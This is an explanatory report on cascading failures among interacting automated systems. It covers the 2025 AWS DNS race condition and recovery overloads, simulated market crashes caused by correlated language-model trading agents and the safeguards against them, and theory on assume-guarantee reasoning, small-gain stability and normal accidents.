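Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt the system in simplified form, with one planner and two enactors. A model checker is a tool that works through the possible orders of events and looks for one that breaks a given rule. Younas's rule was that the programs must never delete the plan in use. The checker found an order in which the fast enactor applied plan 4, the slow one applied plan 3, and the fast one then deleted plan 3. (The second order in the list above is harmless in Younas's model because an enactor skips a plan that no longer exists.)

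*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a second model, based on Younas's. In its first version, an enactor's work on a plan was one indivisible step, and the failure could not occur. The failure appeared once the model split that work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. A test that runs one enactor from start to finish before starting another would miss the fault for the same reason. Both models rely on AWS's account, so they show that AWS's explanation is possible but can't confirm the details.

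Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps indivisible. Enactors may then have to wait for each other, so one slow copy can delay the rest. A simpler repair would be to check whether a plan is in use before deleting it, but another enactor could apply the plan in between, so the check and the deletion would also have to be a single step.

### Recovery overloads other systems

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 am, but other services had problems until the afternoon. One was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A management program had to check in with each of EC2's physical machines every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and these checks used DynamoDB. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

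When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out before it could finish them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Suppose a program can handle 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It clears a queue of 500 in five minutes. With 5,000 waiting, it handles the first 1,000 in time, but then every request it reaches has already expired. If expired requests still take time to process and each one returns to the back of the queue, the program stays busy without completing anything.

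Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. The recovery created a backlog in the system that connects new servers to the network, so some servers started without working connections.

Late network settings caused a safeguard in AWS's Network Load Balancer service to remove working machines. Automatic health checks tested the service's machines and removed any that failed. Some failed only because their network settings hadn't arrived, then passed the next test and returned to service. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system. The overload triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centres, which took more working machines out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the connection errors stopped.

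A different check failed in AWS's customer support system. The system moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account database that didn't respond. But the database returned invalid information, so the system locked out legitimate customers.

### What a single owner can change

The three enactors ran independently, but AWS owned them all and had designed them to work together, so these failures don't require separate owners. The race required two programs changing the same record, and AWS had added the extra enactors in case one failed.

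A single owner can at least test all the programs together. One test order would have exposed the fault at Knight, but AWS would have had to test an unusual delay at exactly the wrong moment. Even in Younas's small model, the checker went through more than 23,000 states before it reported the error.

AWS could make repairs more easily because it owned all the programs involved. It turned off the planner and the enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before restarting them. It also planned to set a hard limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to test how EC2's management program recovers. On Wikipedia, RussBot's developer could correct a shared page but could only recommend a change to Cydebot, which belonged to someone else.

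## Trading agents built on language models

The booksellers' pricing programs and Amazon's DNS software followed written rules, but a language-model agent works from an aim its owner describes in plain English, with no written rule for when to buy or sell. At intervals, the surrounding software puts recent prices, news and the account's holdings into a prompt. The model replies with an order such as "sell 300 shares", which the software sends to a broker.

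The language model is general and could also draft letters or write computer code. As a trader it does a narrow algorithm's job, because the trading software accepts only an order to buy, sell or hold. But its inputs are much less restricted. Each bookseller's program read one number, whereas a trading agent can react to any sentence in its news feed, and its owner can learn how it will react only by testing it.

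In more elaborate designs, several copies of a model act as analysts, a risk manager and a trader, and exchange messages before one of them places an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed the most widely used of these designs, TradingAgents, and found that it needed over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration, whereas a high-frequency trader's program needs less than a tenth of a millisecond.

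### How many agents are trading

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers with some technical skill connect their own agents to its trading platform. In late September it started offering ready-made agents to all its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and can give the agent a one-time instruction, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock, or a standing one, such as to check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions. The agent trades from a separate account. Customers can limit how much it trades at a time and require their approval for each trade.

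Robinhood says that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents with the earlier tool. That is about 0.5% of its customers, and some of those accounts may be idle. Roberts adds that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which would mean about 200 trades a day per account. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same figure as the number of times agents used Robinhood's tools, which is more plausible because looking up a price would also count. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect agents, so the total across all brokers must be higher.

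Customers deploy these agents independently, each giving their own instructions. But many have a reason to choose the same model, because Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, free until the end of the year and charging for the others.

### What three models do with a headline

Wang and Saxena wanted to know what happens when many such agents hold the same share. They first measured how three inexpensive models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

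They gave each model 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. Every description included recent prices and a holding of 300 shares in Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% over five minutes. The investor either had just bought the shares or was holding them at a 3% loss. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

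With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini chose to sell every time and Luna 77% of the time, and they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without it, the models differed:

- **Luna** never traded.
- **DeepSeek** often sold after a large fall if the holding was under water. At −6%, it sold in eight cases out of nine.
- **Gemini** often bought after a fall if the investor had only just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if they were under water.

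The researchers also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models always sold on a fake press release that had cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases involving two other hoaxes, a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

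Gemini's response to the Associated Press tweet shows that tests on famous events can mislead. Given the original tweet, which named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised the old hoax from the original wording, which wouldn't help it detect a new one.

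### A market with 80 shares a second per dollar

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with up to 800 agents, each buying or selling with the probabilities the researchers had measured. The market traded one stock for an hour in one-second steps. The stock was always worth $100, so any lower price was a mispricing. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and reused the same random price movements across settings, so that any difference came from the agents.

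Net selling lowers the price by $0.04 for every 100 shares. This impact can grow fivefold when the price has been volatile, to imitate how liquidity disappeared in 2010. Simulated "value traders" push the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that.

This last rule makes it possible to work out roughly how far a steady sale lowers the price. Suppose somebody sells S shares a second and the price is D dollars too low. The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

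80 × D = S

D = S ÷ 80

| Sale with no agents in the market | Shares a second | S ÷ 80 | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 220,000 shares over five minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 220,000 shares over an hour | 61 | $0.76 | – |

The first two rows are sales that the researchers simulated, and they designed the second to produce a crash about as large as the one in 2010. The formula is almost exact for both. The number of shares matters only because it affects the speed of the sale, so selling the same 220,000 shares over an hour would hardly move the price. The formula doesn't include price impact, and when the researchers halved or doubled it, the two falls barely changed. When they halved the number of value traders, both falls doubled.

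### One false report

The researchers sent the false report of an SEC investigation to 14 out of every 15 agents. Without agents, the report had almost no effect on the price. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were similar.

The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the smaller sale in the table. That sale lowered the price by 2.6%, but the agents lowered it by about 9.6%. The agents that saw the report owned about 112,000 of the shares and put them on the market within roughly four minutes. For that rate of 467 shares a second, the formula gives a fall of $5.83.

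The rest of the fall comes from the size of the orders. Each agent sells all 300 shares at once, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and up to 60 cents in a volatile one. If several orders arrive close together, the price drops well below its average level before the value traders can respond. This effect matters most with 200 agents, since the formula predicts a fall of only $2.92 for them. When the researchers had each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, but 400 still caused one every time.

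In a more demanding test, Luna made a new decision for every agent in the ten minutes after the report, using prices that the agents' own sales had already changed. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, about as often as when the agents followed the measured probabilities.

Each agent followed its instructions, placing a valid order and staying within its position limit. The agents didn't need to respond to each other for their behaviour to be correlated, because they had all read the same false report. One agent selling alone would have lowered the price by only about 12 cents.

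### Agents that sell because the price is falling

In the second experiment, which involved no false news, the researchers had an outside seller dump 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800.

The outside sale starts an amplifying loop. It pushes the price below what the agents paid for their shares, which makes DeepSeek more likely to sell, and its sales lower the price for the agents that decide next. In one run, the agents' orders arrived near the end of the outside sale and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. Their owners ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

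Luna added nothing to the fall because it never sold on price alone. Gemini added less than DeepSeek because it bought some of the cheap shares, and 400 Gemini agents deepened the fall to 10.8%. This comparison, which nobody can make for the 2010 crash, shows that a market of Luna agents can start a crash after a false report but can't amplify one that begins elsewhere.

The smaller outside sale, which normally lowers the price by 2.6%, also caused a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. The 94% figure is less certain because the probabilities come from only nine answers for each market state. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs with a crash varied between 40% and 100%. The result for the larger sale varied much less, from 15.8% to 18.1% with 400 agents.

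The larger sale lowered the price more when the agents made decisions more often. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fell by 35.9%. Each agent still started with only 300 shares, but more of those shares came onto the market while the outside seller was still selling.

### Freezes, limits and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that work outside the model. An automatic freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits prevent an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check prevents an agent from acting on news that only one source has reported. They also tested Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges' existing trading pause for individual stocks.

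The table shows the average of the deepest falls in each setting, with 400 DeepSeek agents in every row except the first.

| Safeguard | False report | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
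| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The false report did not trigger the trading pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the price band had time to move down with the price. In the larger outside sale, the pause took effect about twice per run but removed only about half of the extra fall.

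The source check helps only against false news, and it has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs, close to the rate for 200 agents with no check. A real check could also fail for all agents at once, for example if a second news site copied the first.

Hard limits helped because they stopped agents from trading after a 3% loss. A stop-loss order is triggered by the same loss but sells the shares. With stop-losses, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended in a cascade that lowered the price by more than half. The freeze didn't help because these sales bypassed it. Stop-losses also don't wait for a model to finish its four-minute decision, so the same shares can reach the market much faster.

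The automatic freeze worked best, but it sometimes stopped the agents for no good reason. By a rough calculation from the simulation's random price movements, a fall of about 15 to 25 cents within a minute would trigger it, and two agents selling at the same time can cause such a fall. In an hour without any shock, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher trigger made these needless freezes less common and still contained the crashes.

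The researchers also tested whether a freeze is unfair to investors whose shares really have lost value, using true news that the share was worth 8% less. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and the agents' owners lost 4 to 6 percentage points more than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

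Few designs include these safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found no description of a way to stop trading without first waiting for the model. The code for seven of them is public, and none of the seven enforces a position limit or a loss limit outside the model. They are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, so anyone who connects one to real money has to add the limits or rely on the broker's. Putting the rules into the prompt is a poor substitute. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues, who found that structural changes controlled herding among language-model agents better than written instructions did.

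### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated value traders have unlimited money, and they never doubt the price or leave the market. In 2010 and 2015, many firms that would normally have bought left the market, partly because of their own safeguards. The simulation therefore can't show what happens if an automatic freeze also stops traders the market needs as buyers. Freezing the agents appears to do almost no harm in the simulation because most of them were sellers.

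The agents are also more alike than real ones would be. Each holds 300 shares, a $30,000 position in one company, which is a lot for a small investor, and in most runs they all use the same model and prompt. The researchers relaxed several of these assumptions, with mixed results:

| Change | Runs with a crash after the false report, 200 agents | Same, 400 agents | Fall after the larger outside sale, 400 agents |
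|---|---|---|---|
| None (all DeepSeek) | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Decisions every 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

(The first row comes from a separate set of 30 runs, so its first figure differs slightly from the 92% above.)

Mixing the models made almost no difference after the false report, because all three usually sell in response to it. Having the agents decide at different times helped much more because it spread out their sales, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

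The researchers also gave the agents different personalities, telling some to act as long-term savers and others as "momentum" traders, who follow price trends. The savers did not sell after the false report, so it took more agents to cause a crash. But the momentum traders unexpectedly sold when prices fell even if they used Luna, and 400 Luna agents now deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. Luna was therefore harmless in the main experiment only because the prompt was neutral, and the prompts that real customers write may not be.

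The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market's liquidity. The simulated share is thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 customers would need to own the same share and use agents that make similar decisions. The experiment is good evidence that such a crash is possible with current models, but weak evidence about how likely it is.

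### Language models that don't follow the crowd

Other experiments suggest that language models could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding. The original participants were 32 finance professionals in London.

Each round has eight traders. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. After each turn, everyone sees the result and the price adjusts. A trader who follows the others regardless of the private hint is herding.

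In two versions of the experiment, the models followed their private hints in 61% and 97% of decisions, while the professionals followed theirs in 46% and 51%. The models ignored their hints in fewer than 10% of decisions, and the professionals in about 20%. When the models traded against a hint, they usually traded against the crowd as well.

This independence came partly from a mistake. In one round, earlier sales had lowered the price to 15.52, and an agent with a bad hint decided to buy. It reasoned that a bad hint still left a 30% chance of a value of 100, so the asset was worth 30. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad hints. Together with the agent's own hint, they implied a value of about 7, so the agent could expect to lose about 8. Such mistakes cost the agent money but soften the price fall for everyone else.

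A firm would probably try to correct a model that passed up profitable chances to herd. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable in theory, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment, up from none. The result without that guidance may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave once professional firms have tuned them for profit. It also comes from four models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

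Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran language models through a different classic experiment, in which human traders often produce price bubbles. The models kept the price close to the asset's real value and produced only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's did. This similarity becomes a problem when the shared strategy is bad, because fewer traders are on the other side.

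These findings are consistent with the simulated crashes. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, so an agent that trusted its hint added new information to the market, while Wang and Saxena gave nearly all their agents the same false report. Traders who rely on their own information make a market more stable only if that information differs from trader to trader. Hansen and Lee's definition of herding explicitly excludes traders who act alike because they use the same models.

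### When the mistakes are shared

In one variation of their experiment, Hansen and Lee used red for a good hint and green for a bad one, the reverse of the usual meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. Every agent running on that model would have made the same error at the same time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross et al., 2026) found that more capable models were more likely to jointly fail to correct a wrong price in a simulated market. When the agents shared misleading information, the market was less stable than one with only "noise traders", who trade without any information.

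Using models from different companies may also help less than expected. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match 33% of the time by chance. The mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

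Another study they cite found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for equally correlated forecasts shows how little it would help to add more:

independent equivalent = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is about 0.68, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand to fewer than 1.5. Ten thousand accounts with separate owners could likewise reflect very few independent opinions.

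The central argument of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is that a financial system can usually absorb one institution's mistake because the others haven't made it. But if many institutions depend on the same AI systems, one fault can affect all of them at once. Lee also co-wrote the Federal Reserve experiment on herding.

Evidence from agents that trade with real money is still scarce. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading tournament in which the agents all ran on one Qwen model. It counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents' accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. Shared prompts and a shared model probably contributed, but ordinary speculation can produce the same pattern, and the study didn't separate the causes.

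The same study found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Agents running on the same model can therefore trade in opposite directions, presumably because their owners' instructions and holdings differ. But a period counts as two-sided even if one agent buys while 30 sell. The net amount sold per minute would be a better measure of the danger, since the speed of net selling lowers the price in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

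## What the cases share, and when component guarantees hold for the whole

The language-model agents crashed a simulated market while following their instructions, much as two one-line pricing rules raised the price of a book to $23.7 million. The table compares ten cases by what was interacting, whether each part worked, whether the harm depended on the interaction, how long it took and what ended it.

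| Case | Components | Shared environment | Did each part work as built? | Was interaction needed? | Time to harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A selling program, high-frequency traders' programs, firms' automatic stops | Futures and share order books | Mostly | Very likely, for most of the fall | 13 minutes | Probably a five-second pause, then returning buyers |
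| Booksellers, 2011 | Two pricing programs | Prices on Amazon | Yes | Yes | Weeks | One seller cut its price |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One order router | Share order books | No | No | 45 minutes | Staff stopped the router |
| Penny sales, 2014 | One repricing tool with many users | Prices on Amazon | Probably not | Probably not | Within an hour | Unclear |
| Trading pauses, August 2015 | Price bands, market makers' programs, risk limits | Fund and share prices | Mostly | Yes, for much of the disruption | Minutes | Returning buyers, after repeated pauses |
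| Crypto liquidations, October 2025 | Liquidation rules on several exchanges | Crypto prices | Apparently | Probably, for the depth of the fall | Minutes | Unclear |
| Learned high prices (simulated) | Two learning programs | Market prices | Yes, though they may have learned mistakes | Yes | About 850,000 periods | Nothing |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010–12 | Two editing bots | Wikipedia pages | Yes | Yes | About six weeks per cycle | Unclear |
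| Amazon's DNS failure, 2025 | One planner, three enactors | A DNS record | Each followed its rules | Yes | At once, when the steps fell in the wrong order | Engineers repaired it by hand |
| Language-model traders (simulated) | Up to 800 agents | One share's price | Yes | Yes, through correlated selling | Minutes | Other traders' buying or, in some runs, a freeze |

How fast the harm grew depended largely on how often the programs acted, which ranged from once a day for the booksellers' programs to many times a second for trading programs. In most of the cases with a known ending, a person, an exchange or traders outside the loop stopped the harm. The programs' own rules seldom stopped it, because most of the programs were doing what those rules required.

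### Four mechanisms

In an amplifying loop, a program's output comes back to it enlarged. This happened to prices in the booksellers' case, to forced sales on crypto exchanges and probably to trading volume in the Flash Crash. These loops have different limits. A liquidation cascade can continue only while there are accounts to close, and a selling program only while it has contracts to sell. Two programs raising a listed price have no such limit, so the book's price could get much further from a sensible value than any share index could.

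Algorithms can behave alike without a feedback loop between them. The simulated agents sold because they had all read the same false report, and thousands of items on Amazon cost a penny because their sellers used the same tool. Engineers call the equivalent problem in machinery common-mode failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the new oil plugs. Having three engines on a plane or ten market makers in a market adds protection only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

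A program can also mistake another program's output for information about the world. The selling program in the Flash Crash used volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, but much of that volume came from high-frequency traders reselling the same contracts. Binance valued customers' USDe at the price in its own market, and forced sales could push that price down.

Dulac and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. Based on the information they had, the engineers had written the software to treat such signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both performed correctly. Checking inputs for errors gives little protection against this kind of mistake, because the inputs can be accurate,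 as the volume figures were in the Flash Crash.

Finally, safeguards can make firms withdraw from the market together, a type of correlated behaviour that needs a different remedy. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) says that market makers' systems paused "as they were designed to do" in 2010. Giving more firms the same safeguard would have removed more buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses imposed by the exchange, with an auction to restart trading, so that firms return together without having to guess when the others will come back. The repeated pauses of August 2015 showed that this remedy depends heavily on how trading restarts.

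### Cases that do not fit

Knight's router and the penny sales are mainly malfunctions, and RealPage's rent software was a single vendor's system.

In three other cases, the programs worked and no quantity grew out of control. The learning programs in the pricing simulations formed a damping loop, which did harm by settling at a high price. Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits in a loop that neither grew nor died out. Amazon's DNS failure needed only one unlucky sequence of steps. It most resembles a misreading, since the slow enactor relied on an outdated check, but one company owned all the programs. A monitor that checked only for fast-growing prices or volumes would have missed all three.

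### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a whole system is safe by checking one part at a time. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. For each component, an engineer states assumptions about its surroundings and what the component guarantees if they are true. The whole system is safe if the other components' guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions.

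*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for such a claim. It means that whenever component M is part of a system in which assumption A holds, property P holds too. The simplest rule for two components has two steps:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ (with M₁ in the system, P holds as long as A does)

⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ (with M₂ in the system, A holds whatever else happens)

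If both claims are true, P holds when the two components run together.

The $200 price ceiling suggested earlier for the bookseller profnath is a guarantee that holds whatever bordeebook does. Bordeebook's program charges at most $254.12 as long as profnath's price stays at or below $200. From these two guarantees, we can prove without simulating the two programs together that both prices are limited.

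Without the ceiling, each program can guarantee a limit on its own price only if the other's price is also limited. Profnath's price is sure to stay at or below $200 only if bordeebook's is no more than $200.34. That in turn requires profnath's price to be no more than $157.67, which requires bordeebook's to be no more than $157.94. The required limits fall by about 21% each time round, so no limit above zero satisfies both programs.

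Guarantees that assume each other need particular care. Suppose two market makers are the only buyers of a share, and each runs a program that keeps a bid for 500 shares in the order book if the book held bids for at least 1,000 shares a second earlier. Each owner can truthfully claim that their program will keep bidding as long as the other does. But the two claims don't prove that there are any bids, since both are also true when the book is empty.

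If the book is full at the start and nothing else interferes, the claims prove that it will be full every second after that. But if one firm's connection fails for a second, bids for only 500 shares remain. Both programs then stop bidding and never start again.

The simple two-step rule doesn't allow circular reasoning. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) notes that researchers have proposed rules that do. These generally need a safe starting point, such as the full order book.

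In practice, finding the right assumptions is difficult. The review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) reports that people have traditionally had to supply them by hand, which has limited the method's use, though some newer techniques can learn them automatically. Finding them is even harder when the components have different owners who can't inspect each other's programs. The next table reconstructs some of the assumptions behind the Flash Crash. There is no sign that anyone had written them down together beforehand.

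| Component | What its owner relied on | What this assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund's selling program | Selling at 9% of volume would not move the price far | High volume meant many lasting buyers | High-frequency traders resold contracts to each other |
| High-frequency trader's program | It could quickly resell what it bought | Somebody else wanted to hold the contracts | Few buyers were left except similar programs |
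| Market maker's automatic stop | The firm could leave without harming the market | Other firms would keep trading | Many stopped or cut back at the same time |
| Small investor's stop-loss order | The sale would take place near the trigger price | There would be bids near that price | In some shares, only stub quotes were left |

All four assumptions were about other traders' behaviour, and none of those traders had guaranteed it.

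### The small-gain condition

The small-gain condition is a numerical test from control theory, the mathematics of feedback, for whether connected systems will stay stable. It goes back to work by Zames, Sandberg and others. According to Ingalls, in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems*, its most common use is probably to check that systems that are stable alone remain stable once connected.

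Each system has a gain, which limits how large its response can be to a disturbance of a given size. Suppose the first system turns a disturbance of size s into one no larger than γ₁(s), and the second then turns that into one no larger than γ₂(γ₁(s)). *A Unified Stability Analysis Approach for a Class of Interconnected System* (2015) gives the condition for two systems, which in this notation is:

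γ₂(γ₁(s)) < s for every disturbance s above zero

If the gains around a loop are fixed multipliers, their product has to be below one for every disturbance to come back smaller and eventually die out. The booksellers' product was about 1.2684, which is also why no pair of price limits could satisfy both of their programs. Control theorists have combined this small-gain condition with assume-guarantee reasoning, and *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a small-gain theorem for such assumptions and guarantees.

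In the simple model of the Flash Crash, the loop passes only if m, the number of further trades that each contract sold sets off, is below about 11. The mutual fund company could not have known m, which depended on other firms' programs.

The seller could have made m irrelevant by capping the new sale at 250 contracts a minute. Its earlier sale of the same size had averaged less than that. Nine percent of the model's ordinary volume is 1,350 contracts a minute, so the program would always have sold at the cap, however much other programs traded. The loop gain would have been zero, and the sale would have taken five hours.

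Some loops fail the condition and are still stable, because it is based on each system's largest possible response, and those responses may never occur together. For example, one program might react strongly only to rising prices while the other only pushes prices down. A loop that meets the condition can still do harm. In the simple model of forced liquidations, a gain of 0.83 turned a 4% fall into a 24% fall.

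*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the condition to more than two systems. The gains between every pair of systems are put in a matrix. When the gains are fixed multipliers, the usual requirement is that the matrix's spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which disturbances across the whole network grow or shrink in each round.

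The number of programs can therefore matter even if each one reacts only weakly. Suppose each program sells 10 shares for every 100 that the others together sold in the previous minute, and that every program starts by selling 100 shares:

| Number of programs | Growth factor per minute | Each program's sales ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | Practically none |
| 6 | 0.5 | Less than 1 share |
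| 11 | 1.0 | 100 shares |
| 16 | 1.5 | About 5,770 shares |

Any two of these programs are very stable together, so testing them in pairs would find nothing wrong. To judge the risk, an owner would need to know how many similar programs were trading, and in an open market that number can change without notice.

### What adds up and what does not

Some guarantees hold for the whole without any such analysis. Suppose five programs, each with a hard limit of 200 shares, sell one after another into the order book from the start of this account. The book contains bids for 300 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.99, 500 at $9.90, 500 at $9.50 and 1,000 at $9.00.

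| Program | Total sold so far | Best bid if nobody cancels | Best bid if the $9.90 buyer cancels after the second sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Second | 400 | $9.99 | $9.99 |
| Third | 600 | $9.90 | $9.50 |
| Fourth | 800 | $9.90 | $9.50 |
| Fifth | 1,000 | $9.50 | $9.00 |

Together, the five programs can sell at most 1,000 shares, whatever happens in the market. If customers can keep adding programs, an outside party, such as the broker or exchange, has to limit either the number of programs or the total number of shares they can sell.

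The limit on orders doesn't usefully limit how far the price can fall. Tested alone on the full book, any of the five programs would leave the best bid at $10.00, so each owner could conclude that selling 200 shares doesn't move the price. Together the programs lower it by 5%, or by 10% if one buyer leaves. If every serious bid below $9.99 disappeared, only 500 of the 1,000 shares would sell for $9.99 or more, and the rest might sell for a penny each.

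Buyers may leave a market because others are selling. Cespa and Vives (2025), in *Market opacity and fragility*, model a market in which some of the traders who could supply liquidity can't see the order flow clearly. A small shortage of liquidity can then grow into a rout, and the traders who face the highest trading costs trade the most. In the model, people are better off overall with more transparency or more dealers who are always present. The model doesn't show how often shortages grow this way in real markets.

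An exchange can limit the fall directly by rejecting trades below a certain price. But then some sellers may be unable to sell.

### Are such accidents normal?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that some technologies will inevitably have accidents, however carefully people run them. The theory applies to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that people can't see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they were inevitable, even if rare.

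The Flash Crash fits this description well. Kirilenko and colleagues describe "unrelated trading algorithms" whose effects can cascade through the whole financial market. Price changes passed from the E-mini to the SPY fund within milliseconds. The booksellers' case fits badly, since their loop consisted of two multiplications and took weeks to produce remarkable prices. The booksellers missed the problem because each could see only one of the rules, so even a very simple system can fail this way if nobody can see the whole.

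Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. This argument is weaker against electronic markets than against nuclear plants. Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes temporarily shake some traders' confidence but probably do little damage to how markets allocate money and risk.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, agrees with Perrow that interactions are important but is more optimistic that accidents can be prevented. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her view that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She, Dulac and Marais give the example of a valve in an industrial plant. Engineers can tell how reliable the valve is by examining it alone, but they can't tell whether the plant is safe without knowing how the valve affects everything else. Leveson and her co-authors also distinguish reliability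 from safety, because a perfectly reliable part can follow an instruction that is dangerous in its new surroundings.

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts or extra protection. They accept that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Amazon's DNS failure is a more recent example, since it could not have happened with a single enactor.

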